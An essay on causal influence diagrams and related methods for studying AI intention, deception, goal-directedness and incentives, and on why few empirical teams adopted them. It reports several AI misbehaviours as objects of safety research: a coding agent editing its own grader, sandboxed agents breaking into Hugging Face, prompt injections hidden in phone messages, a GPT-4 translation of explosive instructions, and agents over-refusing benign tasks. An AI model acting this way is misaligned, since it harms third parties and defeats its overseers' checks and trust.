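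The news app illustrates how intention differs from an incentive. The app shows the extreme article because it gets 1.32 clicks. If the neutral article were certain to have the same effect on opinions as the extreme one, it would get 0.6 + 0.82 = 1.42 clicks, and the app would no longer choose the extreme article. The app therefore intends to change opinions.

In the other version of the example, the neutral article is so popular that the app shows it and gets 1.44 clicks. The extreme article would get only 0.5 + 0.54 = 1.04 clicks if it had the same effect on opinions as the neutral one, so the app isn't choosing the neutral article for its effect on opinions. The app still has an instrumental control incentive over opinions, but it doesn't intend to influence them.

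In symbols, let π be the agent's policy, U its total utility and Y a set of variables. Leaving aside one refinement, the agent intends the values that Y takes under π if there is an alternative policy π̂ for which

E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U_{Y_π}],

and no smaller set of variables satisfies the inequality. U_{Y_π} is the utility when every variable in Y has the value it would have had under π. The refinement is that the definition holds these values fixed only in as many circumstances as the inequality requires. Suppose a user sometimes falls asleep with a video playing. The recommender gets credit for the viewing time, but it would have got that credit whatever it showed, so it did not intend the user to "watch" in this case.

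Ward and colleagues prove that the path test for an instrumental control incentive is also sound and complete for intention, at least in problems with a single decision.

Intention also depends on what the agent believes. In a long-discussed philosophical example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he didn't intend to kill him by running over that pedestrian. Since an AI system's beliefs are difficult to examine, Ward and colleagues add a behavioural definition, under which an evaluator fixes an outcome and checks whether the agent acts differently. The two definitions agree if the agent adapts optimally to every intervention and changes its policy only when it benefits.

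They argue that OpenAI's GPT-4 comes close enough to this ideal for the test to be informative, because it adapts to its prompt across a wide range of tasks. They fixed an outcome by stating in the prompt that it had already happened.

| Task | What the user adds or says | How GPT-4's reply changes | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user who may be having a heart attack asks about chewing aspirin | An ambulance is already on the way | From telling the user to call for help and not self-treat to recommending aspirin | GPT-4 intended the user to seek help |
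| Get the user to say "banana" | The user mentions a banana | It stops hinting | It intended "banana" |
| Get the user to say "banana" | The user mentions an apple | It keeps hinting at a banana | It did not intend "apple" |
| Get the user to say "banana", which the user will do only after saying "monkey" | The user says "monkey" | It moves on to hinting at "banana" | It intended "monkey" as a means |
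| Translate French instructions for making C-4, an explosive | The user already knows how to make C-4 | From translating to refusing | It intended the user to learn how to make C-4 |

The last result is suspicious, and Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have connected the instructions with C-4 until the user named it, in which case, like Louis, it did not intend the outcome. Or it may have understood the instructions from the start, and the mention of C-4 made it give more weight to avoiding harm, in which case the original translation may have been intentional. Both explanations fit GPT-4's replies.

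The problem arises because a sentence in a prompt is a poor substitute for an intervention. Fixing an outcome in a structural causal model leaves everything that doesn't depend on it unchanged, but telling a language model about the outcome also gives it new information, including information about the user. A control prompt could help, such as one in which the user names C-4 but says they have never made it. If GPT-4 refused that request too, the word "C-4" would probably explain the refusal. The apple prompt is a control of this kind in the banana game.

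Ward and colleagues also apply the test to existing results from CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs to the right to collect a coin. An agent trained with the coin always at the end of the level ignored a coin placed directly in front of it and kept running, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Agents trained with coins in many places went for the coin, so they pass the test. A full test would also check every smaller set of outcomes, which the researchers call infeasible in practice.

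This is experimental use on a very small scale. The GPT-4 results are individual replies with no success rates, and the researchers themselves judged whether a reply's meaning had changed. The test uses causal theory's idea of fixing an outcome, but an evaluator can run it without drawing a graph.

In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024), Ward and a different group of co-authors later built benchmarks around the same definition to check whether language models consistently intend helpful, harmless and instrumentally useful outcomes. Benchmarks can show whether a result holds across many prompts, but the paper's heart attack example still fixes the outcome by having the user mention it.

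### Deception

A model that repeats a common mistake misleads people without deceiving them. To separate the two, Ward, Toni, Belardinelli and Everitt (2023), in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, combined intention with a behavioural definition of belief. As Sahbane and colleagues restate it, an agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed that the statement was true, and would have acted differently had it observed that the statement was false. One agent deceives another about a statement if three conditions hold:

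1. The first agent intentionally causes the second agent's decision.
2. The second agent believes the statement, and the statement is false.
3. The first agent does not believe the statement.

Sahbane and colleagues' first game, in which a weak defender bluffs by defending, meets all three conditions. The opponent doesn't attack. It would have made the same choice if it had seen that the defender was strong, but would have attacked if it had seen that the defender was weak, so it believes that the defender is strong. The defender has observed that it is weak, so it doesn't share this belief.

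The defender meets the condition about intention because it bluffs in order to prevent an attack. It is strong 90% of the time. If it always defends, it averages 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 points. If it honestly retreats when weak, the opponent attacks and the average falls to 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. But if the opponent were certain not to attack, the honest policy would average 3 points and the defender would prefer it.

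These checks are easy in a game with a few possible moves. With a language model, an evaluator would have to find out how the model would act if it had observed the truth of a statement, how it would act if the listener's decision were already settled, and how the listener would act after learning the truth. The first two would probably require changing the prompt, which raises the same problem as in the C-4 example. The third requires a real person or a model of one.

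The abstract of the 2023 paper reports experiments on reinforcement learning agents and language models, including language models with the goal of being evaluated as truthful. According to the abstract, the paper's graphical criteria for deception can be used to reduce deception in both. These experiments use more of the causal theory than the intention tests do. Language models have generally not been trained on path-specific objectives, but this work may be an exception, because such objectives apply graphical criteria by removing a path.

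### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

Deception and intention concern particular outcomes. MacDermott and colleagues wanted to measure how strongly a system pursues a goal at all, and their gridworld measure has a causal definition. They call it maximum entropy goal-directedness. For a policy π and a utility function U, it is

MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π[Σ (log π′(D | what the agent observes) − log(1/n))].

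The sum runs over the agent's decisions D, and n is the number of options at each decision. The candidate policies π′ are models of how an agent pursuing U might behave. For each level of utility an agent could achieve, the set contains the most random policy that achieves it, so the models include no assumptions about the agent beyond its goal and level of success.

When there is only one decision, each candidate chooses an option with probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where β measures how reliably it pursues the goal. The mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and the utility is 1 for reaching the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best-fitting candidate has β = log 2, because 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8. This candidate's predictions give the mouse its score of 0.19.

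Some of the theory behind causal influence diagrams carries over to the measure of goal-directedness, which is zero if no path leads from an agent's decisions to its utility. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a decision influences a target only through certain intermediate variables, the agent is at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the target. An evaluator who suspects that a system has a long-term goal may therefore find evidence in the system's shorter-term effects.

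The evaluator doesn't have to know the goal. If a recommender might be trying to change opinions in some unknown direction, the evaluator can search over many utility functions that depend on opinions and keep the highest score. The algorithm needs no explicit causal model, only the ability to run different policies in the environment and measure the results. But it has to work out the best-fitting behaviour again for each candidate goal, which may be intractable in large environments. If a neural network represents the candidate goals, the search may miss the best one, so the result is a lower bound.

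MacDermott and colleagues hoped that such a measure would help companies track how goal-directed their language models are, but they calculated it only for policies they had constructed in a small grid. This falls just short of experimental use, which requires running a method on a trained system. They also planned to look for goals that depend on a neural network's internal states, which would use information beyond its behaviour.

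### Scoring language models with stacks of blocks

The measure that has been applied to language models uses a different definition of goal-directedness. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) define it as the tendency to use one's available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They object that earlier work, including the maximum entropy measure Everitt helped develop, often equates goal-directedness with performance. For example, a mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time might have poor eyesight or might not care much about cheese, and the maximum entropy measure gives it 0.19 in either case.

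Their score compares what a model achieves with what it could have achieved by using its capabilities fully:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of capabilities − random result).

A score of 1 means the model did as well as it could, even if that wasn't very well, and a score of 0 means it did no better than chance.

In the simplest task, the model has to choose two blocks that make the tallest possible tower. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but the measurements are noisy. Block heights are drawn uniformly from 5 to 10 cm, so with five blocks, a random pair averages 15 cm and the tallest pair averages 17.5 cm. Suppose a model measures well enough to build towers averaging 17.3 cm, but its towers average only 16.5 cm. Its score would be its actual improvement over a random pair divided by the improvement it could have achieved, which is 1.5 / 2.3,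 or about 0.65.

To estimate the 17.3, the researchers first had each model only measure one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 attempts at the tower, adding errors of that size to the true heights and choosing the pair of blocks that looked tallest. In other tasks, the model had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, build such towers despite random disturbances and distracting text, or do all of this without knowing the heights in advance. The researchers tested each task's component skills separately in the same way.

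Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. They ran each task 30 times with three blocks, 30 times with four and 30 times with five. Most of the models were not fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but they seemed to fall somewhat short on the tasks that required measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task.

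In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take several measurements, but it didn't take any more and built a poor tower as a result. A single measurement of a 10 cm block is typically off by about 1 cm, which is more than the average gap of 0.8 cm between neighbouring blocks when five are ordered by height.

The longer text of the larger tasks did not explain the drop. The score also differed from raw ability. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built a specified set of towers almost perfectly, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan what to build, so they got lower scores. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score measures a fairly general property.

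The researchers also told Gemini 2.0 Flash either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter. Encouragement improved its towers and discouragement made them worse, but even with encouragement the model fell far short of what it could have done.

A low score can have other explanations. Developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short, which conflicts with measuring a block twenty times. The score covers only the goal in the prompt, so it can't distinguish a model with little drive from one that is pursuing something else. It also depends on the assumptions that a model tries harder on a small task than on a large one and knows how to combine the parts. The researchers found that the models nearly always had the right plan but needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best.

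The results leave out models that reason at length before answering, because they often made up the environment's responses. All eight tested models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems.

The definition includes no causal graph, path test or intervention on the environment's rules. An evaluator needs a task that divides into parts and a way to simulate the whole from the parts. The measure grew out of research on agency by some of the same people, but experiments with it hardly count as a use of causal influence diagrams. Four of the seven authors worked at Google DeepMind. The paper suggests using the score as a metric for training or monitoring, but does not report that any developer had adopted it.

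### Looking inside the model

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) challenges the whole approach. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarises its argument that behavioural measures have problems when goals are coarse or underspecified, when there is uncertainty, and when several agents are involved. Arghal and colleagues add that a system with misaligned goals could behave well during a test because doing so serves those goals, so they examined the model's internal activity as well as its behaviour.

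In one experiment, researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid and asked it to walk to a goal square one step at a time. It chose an optimal move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids (7×7) and 78.7% of the time on the largest (15×15). Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

In a more revealing test, a locked door blocked the route to the goal, and the model collected the key and reached the goal in every run. When the door was removed, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key. The researchers suspect the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

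This test resembles the step in agent discovery that separates goals from means. In that step, the experimenter breaks the link between a variable and its consequences and checks whether the agent still tries to influence the variable. An agent that pursued the key only to open the door would have ignored it once the door was gone. Arghal and colleagues present the test as a study of distraction, not as an application of the agent discovery algorithm, but it shows that a similar experiment is easy to run on a language model.

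To study how the model represented the grid, the researchers trained small classifiers called probes to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity. On eleven-by-eleven grids, the best probe identified 75.7% of squares correctly. It usually placed the model and the goal near their true positions, but recovered little detail about the walls.

The researchers then checked whether moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one. On average, 57.9% of them would have been, which suggests that many of the errors came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of effort. Some of these matches must be coincidences, because there are only four possible moves and two of them are often equally good. At every grid size, the reconstructed grids also explained the model's moves slightly less well overall than the real grids did.

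The probes show that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. The researchers tested this by replacing parts of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid where the model or the goal was somewhere else. This changed the model's choice of move only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once, and only at certain positions in the text. They leave the causal link between the information and the model's moves as an open problem. The study evaluates goal-directedness experimentally, but it doesn't use a causal influence diagram either.

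### Causal Influence Prompting

The diagrams themselves appear in a method from KAIST, a South Korean university. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, have a language model draw a diagram of its own task and consult it before acting. The method has three steps:

1. The model reads the user's instruction and the list of available actions, then builds a diagram by calling functions that add nodes and arrows. A checking function reports errors such as loops or disconnected parts.
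2. The program turns the diagram into text and puts it at the start of the prompt. Before each action, the model identifies which node matches its current stage and reasons about how to act more safely and helpfully.
3. After each action, the model may revise the diagram in light of what it has seen.

In one test, a user asked a phone assistant to share the most recent text message, which contained a verification code. The model, whose diagram included a node for privacy violations, asked for the user's consent before sharing the code. With an ordinary safety prompt, the same model wrote that it shouldn't share sensitive information, then shared the message.

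The researchers used three benchmarks. In *MobileSafetyBench*, the model controls a simulated Android phone. In *RedCode-Exec*, it is given harmful code to write or run, and in *AgentHarm*, it is asked to carry out harmful tasks with simulated tools. The researchers compared the method with a basic prompt and with an existing safety prompt for each benchmark. The results for *RedCode-Exec*, which has 4,050 test cases, were as follows.

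| Model | Refused, basic prompt | Refused, safety prompt | Refused, diagram | Attack succeeded, safety prompt | Attack succeeded, diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.8% | 30.8% | 46.9% | 54.2% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10.9% | 26.0% | 48.2% | 45.7% | 33.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.1% | 42.3% | 50.7% | 42.9% | 37.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11.3% | 22.3% | 34.8% | 59.9% | 52.1% |

The method helped every model, but at least a third of the attacks still succeeded. On the phone benchmark, GPT-4o refused 28 of the 35 high-risk tasks, compared with about 9 under the safety prompt. The gains on *AgentHarm* were smaller (13 percentage points for GPT-4o), because its tasks are openly harmful and models already refused many of them with the safety prompt.

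Some of the extra caution was unwelcome. Some models completed up to 14% fewer low-risk phone tasks than with the other prompts, mainly because they asked for permission before reading text messages, even when the user had told them to look something up in one. Performance also fell on *AgentHarm*'s benign tasks, which mirror the harmful ones. Hahm and colleagues argue that some of these refusals were reasonable, such as declining to buy distilled water on the dark web.

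The method roughly tripled the cost of each action. Much of the benefit on the phone benchmark came from revising the diagram. When GPT-4o kept its first diagram, it refused 13 of the 35 high-risk tasks, because many risks appeared only after the task had begun. For example, an instruction to follow a friend's suggestion looks harmless until the model reads the messages and finds plans for a theft. On *RedCode-Exec*, where the harmful code is usually in the instruction, revising the diagram raised the refusal rate by only half a percentage point.

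Hahm and colleagues use almost none of the formal theory. They use PyCID to store the nodes and arrows, but not to test for incentives or calculate an optimal policy. The model is given only names and descriptions, with no equations. In *Agent Incentives*, utility nodes represent what is rewarded in training. Here, the model generates them by listing outcomes to achieve or avoid, so a path from an action to "privacy violation" shows that the model has identified a possible harm, not that it has an incentive to cause one.

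The diagram may still help by organising the model's reasoning. But revising it also makes the model stop after each action and look for new risks, and a plain list of possible consequences might have the same effect. The experiments can't show whether the arrows matter, because they compare the method with two simpler prompting strategies and not with a list that the model revises just as often. On *RedCode-Exec*, a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, could draw and revise the diagrams for GPT-4o with almost no change in the results and at half the cost. Careful causal analysis may therefore not be essential, at least for that benchmark.

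This experiment used causal influence diagrams on working language model agents, though as structured prompts. In ten phone tasks, an attacker had hidden instructions in a message or post. With its own diagram, GPT-4o resisted seven of these attacks, compared with one under the safety prompt, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted all ten, up from seven. Gemini 1.5 Pro improved only from none to one, and Qwen2.5-72B stayed at three. When Gemini and Qwen revised their diagrams, they sometimes added incorrect nodes in response to the attacker's text, a weakness that a diagram drawn by a designer in advance would not have.

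## Why did empirical teams take up so little of this?

In 2024, Carey asked why only "a handful" of later studies had used incentive concepts in practical experiments. By late 2026 the number had grown slightly, but no known case involved a deployed model. Carey offered several explanations. Google DeepMind's safety plan gives general reasons for preferring other kinds of work, and the remaining explanations are inferences from what researchers did.

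### One laboratory's plan

One would most expect to find these methods in use at Google DeepMind. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the company's plan for preventing AI from seriously harming humanity. Everitt, Farquhar and Kenton were all core contributors.

The plan's summary doesn't name causal influence diagrams, path-specific objectives or agent discovery. Its main defence against misaligned AI is better oversight during training. For example, two copies of a model might point out flaws in each other's answers to help a human judge spot mistakes the judge would have missed alone. If training fails anyway, access controls and monitoring should limit the damage, much as a company protects itself against an untrusted employee. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, supports both defences. So do "safer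 design patterns", such as limiting how much a model explores, which makes it less likely to discover reward hacks.

A summary shows a laboratory's priorities and may omit much of what its researchers use. Google DeepMind's plan also doesn't cover what OpenAI and Anthropic do, or what appears in system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. But unfamiliarity can't explain Google DeepMind's priorities, because people who invented the methods helped write the plan.

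Shah and his co-authors think powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, so they want measures that developers could apply at short notice. They concentrate on what fits easily into current training methods, and give priority to research areas that already have empirical support or seem necessary. They accept that other approaches might offer stronger theoretical guarantees, but doubt these will be ready in time. They still recommend some investment in longer-term bets, including agent foundations (the mathematical theory of agents).

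That is a stated policy, but applying it to the causal methods is an inference. Path-specific objectives do badly by this standard because they usually need a simulator of the people or systems they are meant to protect. MONA does much better because it mostly requires cutting episodes into single steps and finding an overseer. The policy would therefore favour MONA, the method that draws least on the diagrams.

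### What Carey thought

Carey's first answer was that someone has to know the causal relationships. Designers who want to train a recommender on a path-specific objective need either the recommender's own causal model of how it changes users' preferences or a model of how those preferences would develop without it. Most leading AI systems don't use explicit causal models, and user data can be expensive.

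Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt argued in 2024 that an agent must know the causal structure of its environment to do well under a wide enough range of interventions. If so, designers might be able to use the agent's knowledge instead of collecting their own. Carey was cautious about this idea. Real systems can't cope with every change to their environment, so they may lack the full causal model. Whatever they do know may be spread over millions of weights, where it is hard to read or edit.

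The theorem also covers only knowledge of what interventions do. An instrumental control incentive is defined by a nested counterfactual, which describes a situation that can't occur, and an agent has less reason to know what would happen in such a situation.

Carey was also concerned that a redesigned system might perform worse than the original. Heath had a similar problem when he replaced MONA's exact approval with a learned version. He concluded that the engineering problem had shifted from proving the concept to building approval models with enough foresight to be useful. His evidence is thin, but a developer would have to solve that problem before using MONA on a product.

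Finally, the graphical tests can show whether an incentive is possible but not how strong it is. Carey found this limiting in his own work on safe shutdown, where much depended on exactly how one variable responded to another. He advised researchers to begin with a safety problem and use incentive concepts where they help, instead of developing the concepts and then looking for applications.

He gave the example of getting AI systems to explain their decisions. Response incentives could show which observations and weights would affect an optimal agent's decision. But a full treatment would also need to cover how much each one matters, and whether the system can explain itself at all, which has little to do with incentives.

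### A coding agent that can reach its grader

Another plausible explanation is that the diagrams often show people what they already know. This is an inference, since no researcher seems to have given it as a reason for ignoring the diagrams.

Suppose a company trains a coding agent in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be isolated. A grading script runs the agent's code against hidden tests and gives a reward of 1 if the code passes. Someone has mistakenly put the script in a folder the agent can edit.

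In the diagram, the company wants the agent to use the path that runs from its action through its code to the reward. Another path runs from the action through the grader to the reward, so the agent can have an instrumental control incentive over the grader. An engineer who knew about the folder would see this problem without a diagram, and could fix it by making the folder read-only.

The recommender trained on logs and the actor-critic system are the best evidence against this explanation, because their incentives were not obvious. But the first diagrams of those systems were also misleading. Even a correct diagram can leave out the feature that matters. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) presents a diagram of an agent with a safety layer, then acknowledges that the same diagram fits the baseline agent without one, even though the two agents behave differently.

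A diagram might be more useful if the route to the grader were less direct. For example, the agent might be unable to edit the script but able to edit a library that the script loads. Or the grader might be a language model that reads the comments in the agent's code. Drawing everything that affects the reward could reveal such routes, though a careful checklist might too.

### From incentives to learned behaviour

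If the folder stays writable, the company still needs to know whether training will teach the agent to edit the grader. That depends partly on how often the agent tries it by chance. The table assumes 100,000 training episodes, each with the same probability of an attempt.

| Chance of trying the edit in one episode | Expected attempts | Chance of at least one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | Almost 100% |
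| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.01 | 1% |

A single successful attempt may not be enough to establish the habit. The diagram and the optimal policy are the same in every row, so the company would have to run the agent and read its logs to find out which row applies. By then, it might not need the diagram.

David Lindner made a similar distinction when Filan asked him about an objection to MONA from Richard Ngo. In Ngo's example, an AI system writes a book, and an overseer approves its first paragraph by imagining how the book will turn out. The overseer might correctly foresee that the book will sell well without noticing that it will be propaganda for AI. Lindner accepted that a policy of exploiting this could be optimal under MONA, but thought that training was much less likely to find it, because the early steps would have to look at least as good to the overseer as honest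 ones.

Lindner also said that MONA affects which strategies an agent explores. An agent that has learned good first steps then explores from there. His team looked for theoretical guarantees, but these would have required an assumption about how hard hacks are to discover compared with good strategies. A causal influence diagram doesn't show how hard a strategy is to discover.

A trained system may also pursue something that its training never called for. Shah and his co-authors discuss this in connection with *safety cases*, structured arguments that a system is safe. A developer might argue that a model is too weak to do serious harm, that monitoring would catch harmful behavior, that training gave the model the right incentives, or that inspecting the finished model shows it to be safe. Causal influence diagrams would fit most naturally into the argument about incentives.

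They write that the argument faces a significant challenge from *goal misgeneralisation*, where a model learns a goal that works in training but leads it to do something else in new situations. The developer would have to show that training covered enough of the situations the model will meet, and it is unclear how to do that.

Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, describe a related problem in auditing a finished model. Two reward functions can produce identical outputs in training but very different behaviour afterwards, so the outputs may not reveal which objective the model has learned. Frauen and colleagues suggest identifying the full range of objectives that fit the model's behaviour instead of settling on one.

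This gap is probably the most important reason for the low uptake, since it would remain even if diagrams took no effort to draw and were always correct. But it shouldn't be exaggerated. Ordinary reinforcement learning found the hack in both of MONA's language model tasks, and Langlois and Everitt's small agents behaved much as their incentives predicted. Stronger training should also find more of the available hacks, which would make incentives a better guide to behaviour.

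### Finding the variables

A language model assistant is harder to reduce to a few variables than a recommender, which can be reduced to posts, opinions and clicks. The assistant's inputs may include a long conversation, retrieved documents and information about the user, and its output is free text. Someone who wanted to protect the user's beliefs would have to say which beliefs, and how to measure them. Carey's remarks about knowledge hidden in weights come close to this explanation, but the rest of it is inference.

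Hahm and colleagues provide some counter-evidence, since their language models named sensible variables for phone and coding tasks without help. But those variables were only labels in a prompt. A path-specific objective or an agent discovery experiment would require researchers to measure the variables or intervene on them, which nobody had to do here.

In an undated online comment, Everitt wrote that he suspected someone, apparently Judea Pearl, had been disheartened by how complicated it was to get causal methods working in real-world settings. He thought language models might have revived that person's hopes, because these models can reuse causal relationships that people have already worked out. This is a guess about someone else's state of mind, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that Everitt thought the difficulty was real.

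### Cheaper fixes and the Hugging Face attack

Teams can test a model, watch what it does and patch whatever goes wrong without any causal theory. Even the MONA paper recommended trying better monitoring first for current systems. Shah and his co-authors favour a similar approach for most risks, in which developers release a system in stages and deal with problems as they are reported. They reject it for the most severe harms, where acting only after the harm has occurred would be too late.

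An incident in July 2026 tested this approach. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated worked together to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which evaluates AI systems, described the incident in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration…*, and thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

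This weakens the case for relying on detection. MONA gave its advice in early 2025, and in July 2026 another company suffered the harm before the developer knew the cause.

A causal influence diagram might not have helped. A diagram of the evaluation as designed would have had no arrow from the agents to Hugging Face's systems, because the isolation was supposed to prevent that influence. The path test would then have ruled out an incentive to influence those systems. A missing path is only as reliable as the sandbox, because a security flaw can let agents influence systems that the diagram shows as out of their reach.

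It is also unclear whether MONA would have prevented the attack. The agents' apparent interest in the scorer doesn't show that their training had rewarded this kind of behaviour. The incident more directly shows that developers need stronger containment and closer monitoring while agents are running. Still, it makes it harder to argue that developers can put off safer training methods until reward hacking becomes a serious problem.

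### A small group of researchers

Few people worked on the theory. Everitt co-wrote the first paper and most of the main ones that followed. A field that depends on so few people can stall when they move on. By 2025 Everitt was measuring goal-directedness with block-stacking tasks, and nobody had updated PyCID's code for more than a year.

No researcher appears to have given the group's small size as a reason, and it doesn't explain much. The group had members inside a leading laboratory and colleagues who trained language models. MONA's team was also small, and it ran experiments on Gemini. A shortage of people may explain why the theory still lacks a path test for several agents, or why development of the software stopped. It explains less convincingly why Farquhar, who had led the work on path-specific objectives, used a simpler method when he turned to language models.

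### Causal methods from other sources

Language model developers have neglected other causal methods besides the diagrams. Frauen and colleagues argue that developers underuse causal methods in general because they mostly improve their models by trying things at large scale and seeing what works. Frauen and colleagues think causal inference could help developers learn more from the records they already keep.

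One of their examples is a router, which sends each query to one of several models. If it sends the hard queries to the larger model, that model may look worse in the logs than it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, each model has answered 1,000 queries.

| | Easy queries | Hard queries | Success rate in the logs | Success rate on an even mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 90% of 900 | 40% of 100 | 85% | 65% |
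| Large model | 95% of 100 | 60% of 900 | 63.5% | 77.5% |

The large model is better at both kinds of query but looks much worse in the logs. A causal graph shows that difficulty affects both the router's choice and the result, so an analyst should compare the models on queries of similar difficulty. Unlike the path test for an incentive, this comparison gives developers an estimate they can act on, but only if the logs record everything about the queries that influenced the router.

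Other researchers have used causal ideas to improve reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. Human raters tend to prefer long or flattering answers, and reward models learn to score such answers higher. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a causal graph that separates the intention behind a prompt from irrelevant features of the response, such as its length.

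Their method relies on the idea that a good answer should reveal what the question was, while padding and flattery should not. They trained a small decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from the response. If r is the usual reward and s is the error in the reconstruction, their training in effect replaces r with

r − k·s,

where k sets the strength of the correction. A response that has little to do with the prompt produces a large error and loses reward.

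The decoder ranked an original answer above a rewritten version with different style in 87.7% of cases. On RewardBench, a test of whether reward models rank the better of two answers higher, the correction raised a model's accuracy from 83.22% to 86.83%. Training the decoder took less than an hour on one graphics card. A proper refusal of a harmful request can look off-topic, so Lu and colleagues switch the correction off when the preferred answer seems much less relevant than the rejected one.

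Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist and Update*, worked inside the language model instead. They wanted a model to change its answer when a user offers real evidence but not when the user merely insists. In their test, the model judges which of two possibilities is true, and a user disagrees with its answer. The prompt gives the user's reliability, so the same disagreement can be evidence in one case and mere pressure in another. Pressure alone made a 7-billion-parameter model change its answer 77% of the time.

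To find where the model settles on its answer, they copied part of its internal activity from a run that ended in the opposite answer. This switched the answer 95% of the time. Copying from a run with the same answer had an effect only 3% of the time. The important activity was in the last few of the model's 28 layers.

They then ran the model twice on each prompt, once as written and once with the pressure removed but the evidence left in. During the run with pressure, they replaced the activity in those late layers with the activity from the other run. In 300 trials, the model then resisted all of the pressure and accepted all of the valid evidence. By contrast, a model trained only to resist pressure accepted valid evidence about 1% of the time.

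This is mathematically close to a path-specific objective, because it gives one variable the value it would have had under different conditions. But here the variable is inside a computer program, so a comparison that is very hard to make with human subjects takes only one extra run.

To use the method, someone still has to write a version of the prompt without the pressure, which is difficult when the same sentence contains both pressure and evidence. A version of the method that needs only one run resisted pressure 73% of the time and accepted evidence 97% of the time. The experiments used open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and no laboratory is known to have used the method in a product.

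Neither method grew out of causal influence diagrams. Yang and Yeung trace theirs to earlier research on path-specific fairness and to interchange interventions, which copy a network's activity from one run to another. They call these interventions a standard tool for studying neural networks. Both methods change a component that language model researchers already work with, can be scored on a benchmark, and don't require a model of how a person's opinions develop.

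### Clearer concepts as a result

Low uptake in experiments is a failure only if experiments were the goal. The first aim of Carey's thesis was to make questions about AI safety more precise, organised and clear, and he considers that a success. His main example is Farquhar and colleagues' work, which used instrumental control incentives to bring together concerns about user preferences, training data and other delicate parts of the environment. He thinks the thesis only partly succeeded in its aim of applying the research to the design of safe AI.

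There is some evidence that the clarity helped other people. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an attempt to diagram safety methods that make an agent indifferent to certain events, such as being switched off. Earlier versions of these methods added balancing terms to the agent's reward, and diagrams of those agents didn't show how the indifference worked. The solution was to drop the balancing terms and describe the agent with two diagrams instead of one. According to the paper, the new diagrams make it "trivially obvious" how to combine three safety mechanisms in a single agent. This comes close to using diagrams for design, because looking for a better diagram led to a different way of specifying the agent.

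Lindner's interview is more ambiguous. He pointed out that tampering with a reward and hiding an applicant's nationality in a summary look like different failures but have the same incentive structure. Filan replied that abstraction in alignment research is often pointless, though this was one of the best cases for it. Lindner's point is the kind of insight the diagrams were supposed to provide, and *MONA* contains two such diagrams. But neither man mentioned a diagram, and Lindner made the point in one sentence of plain English.
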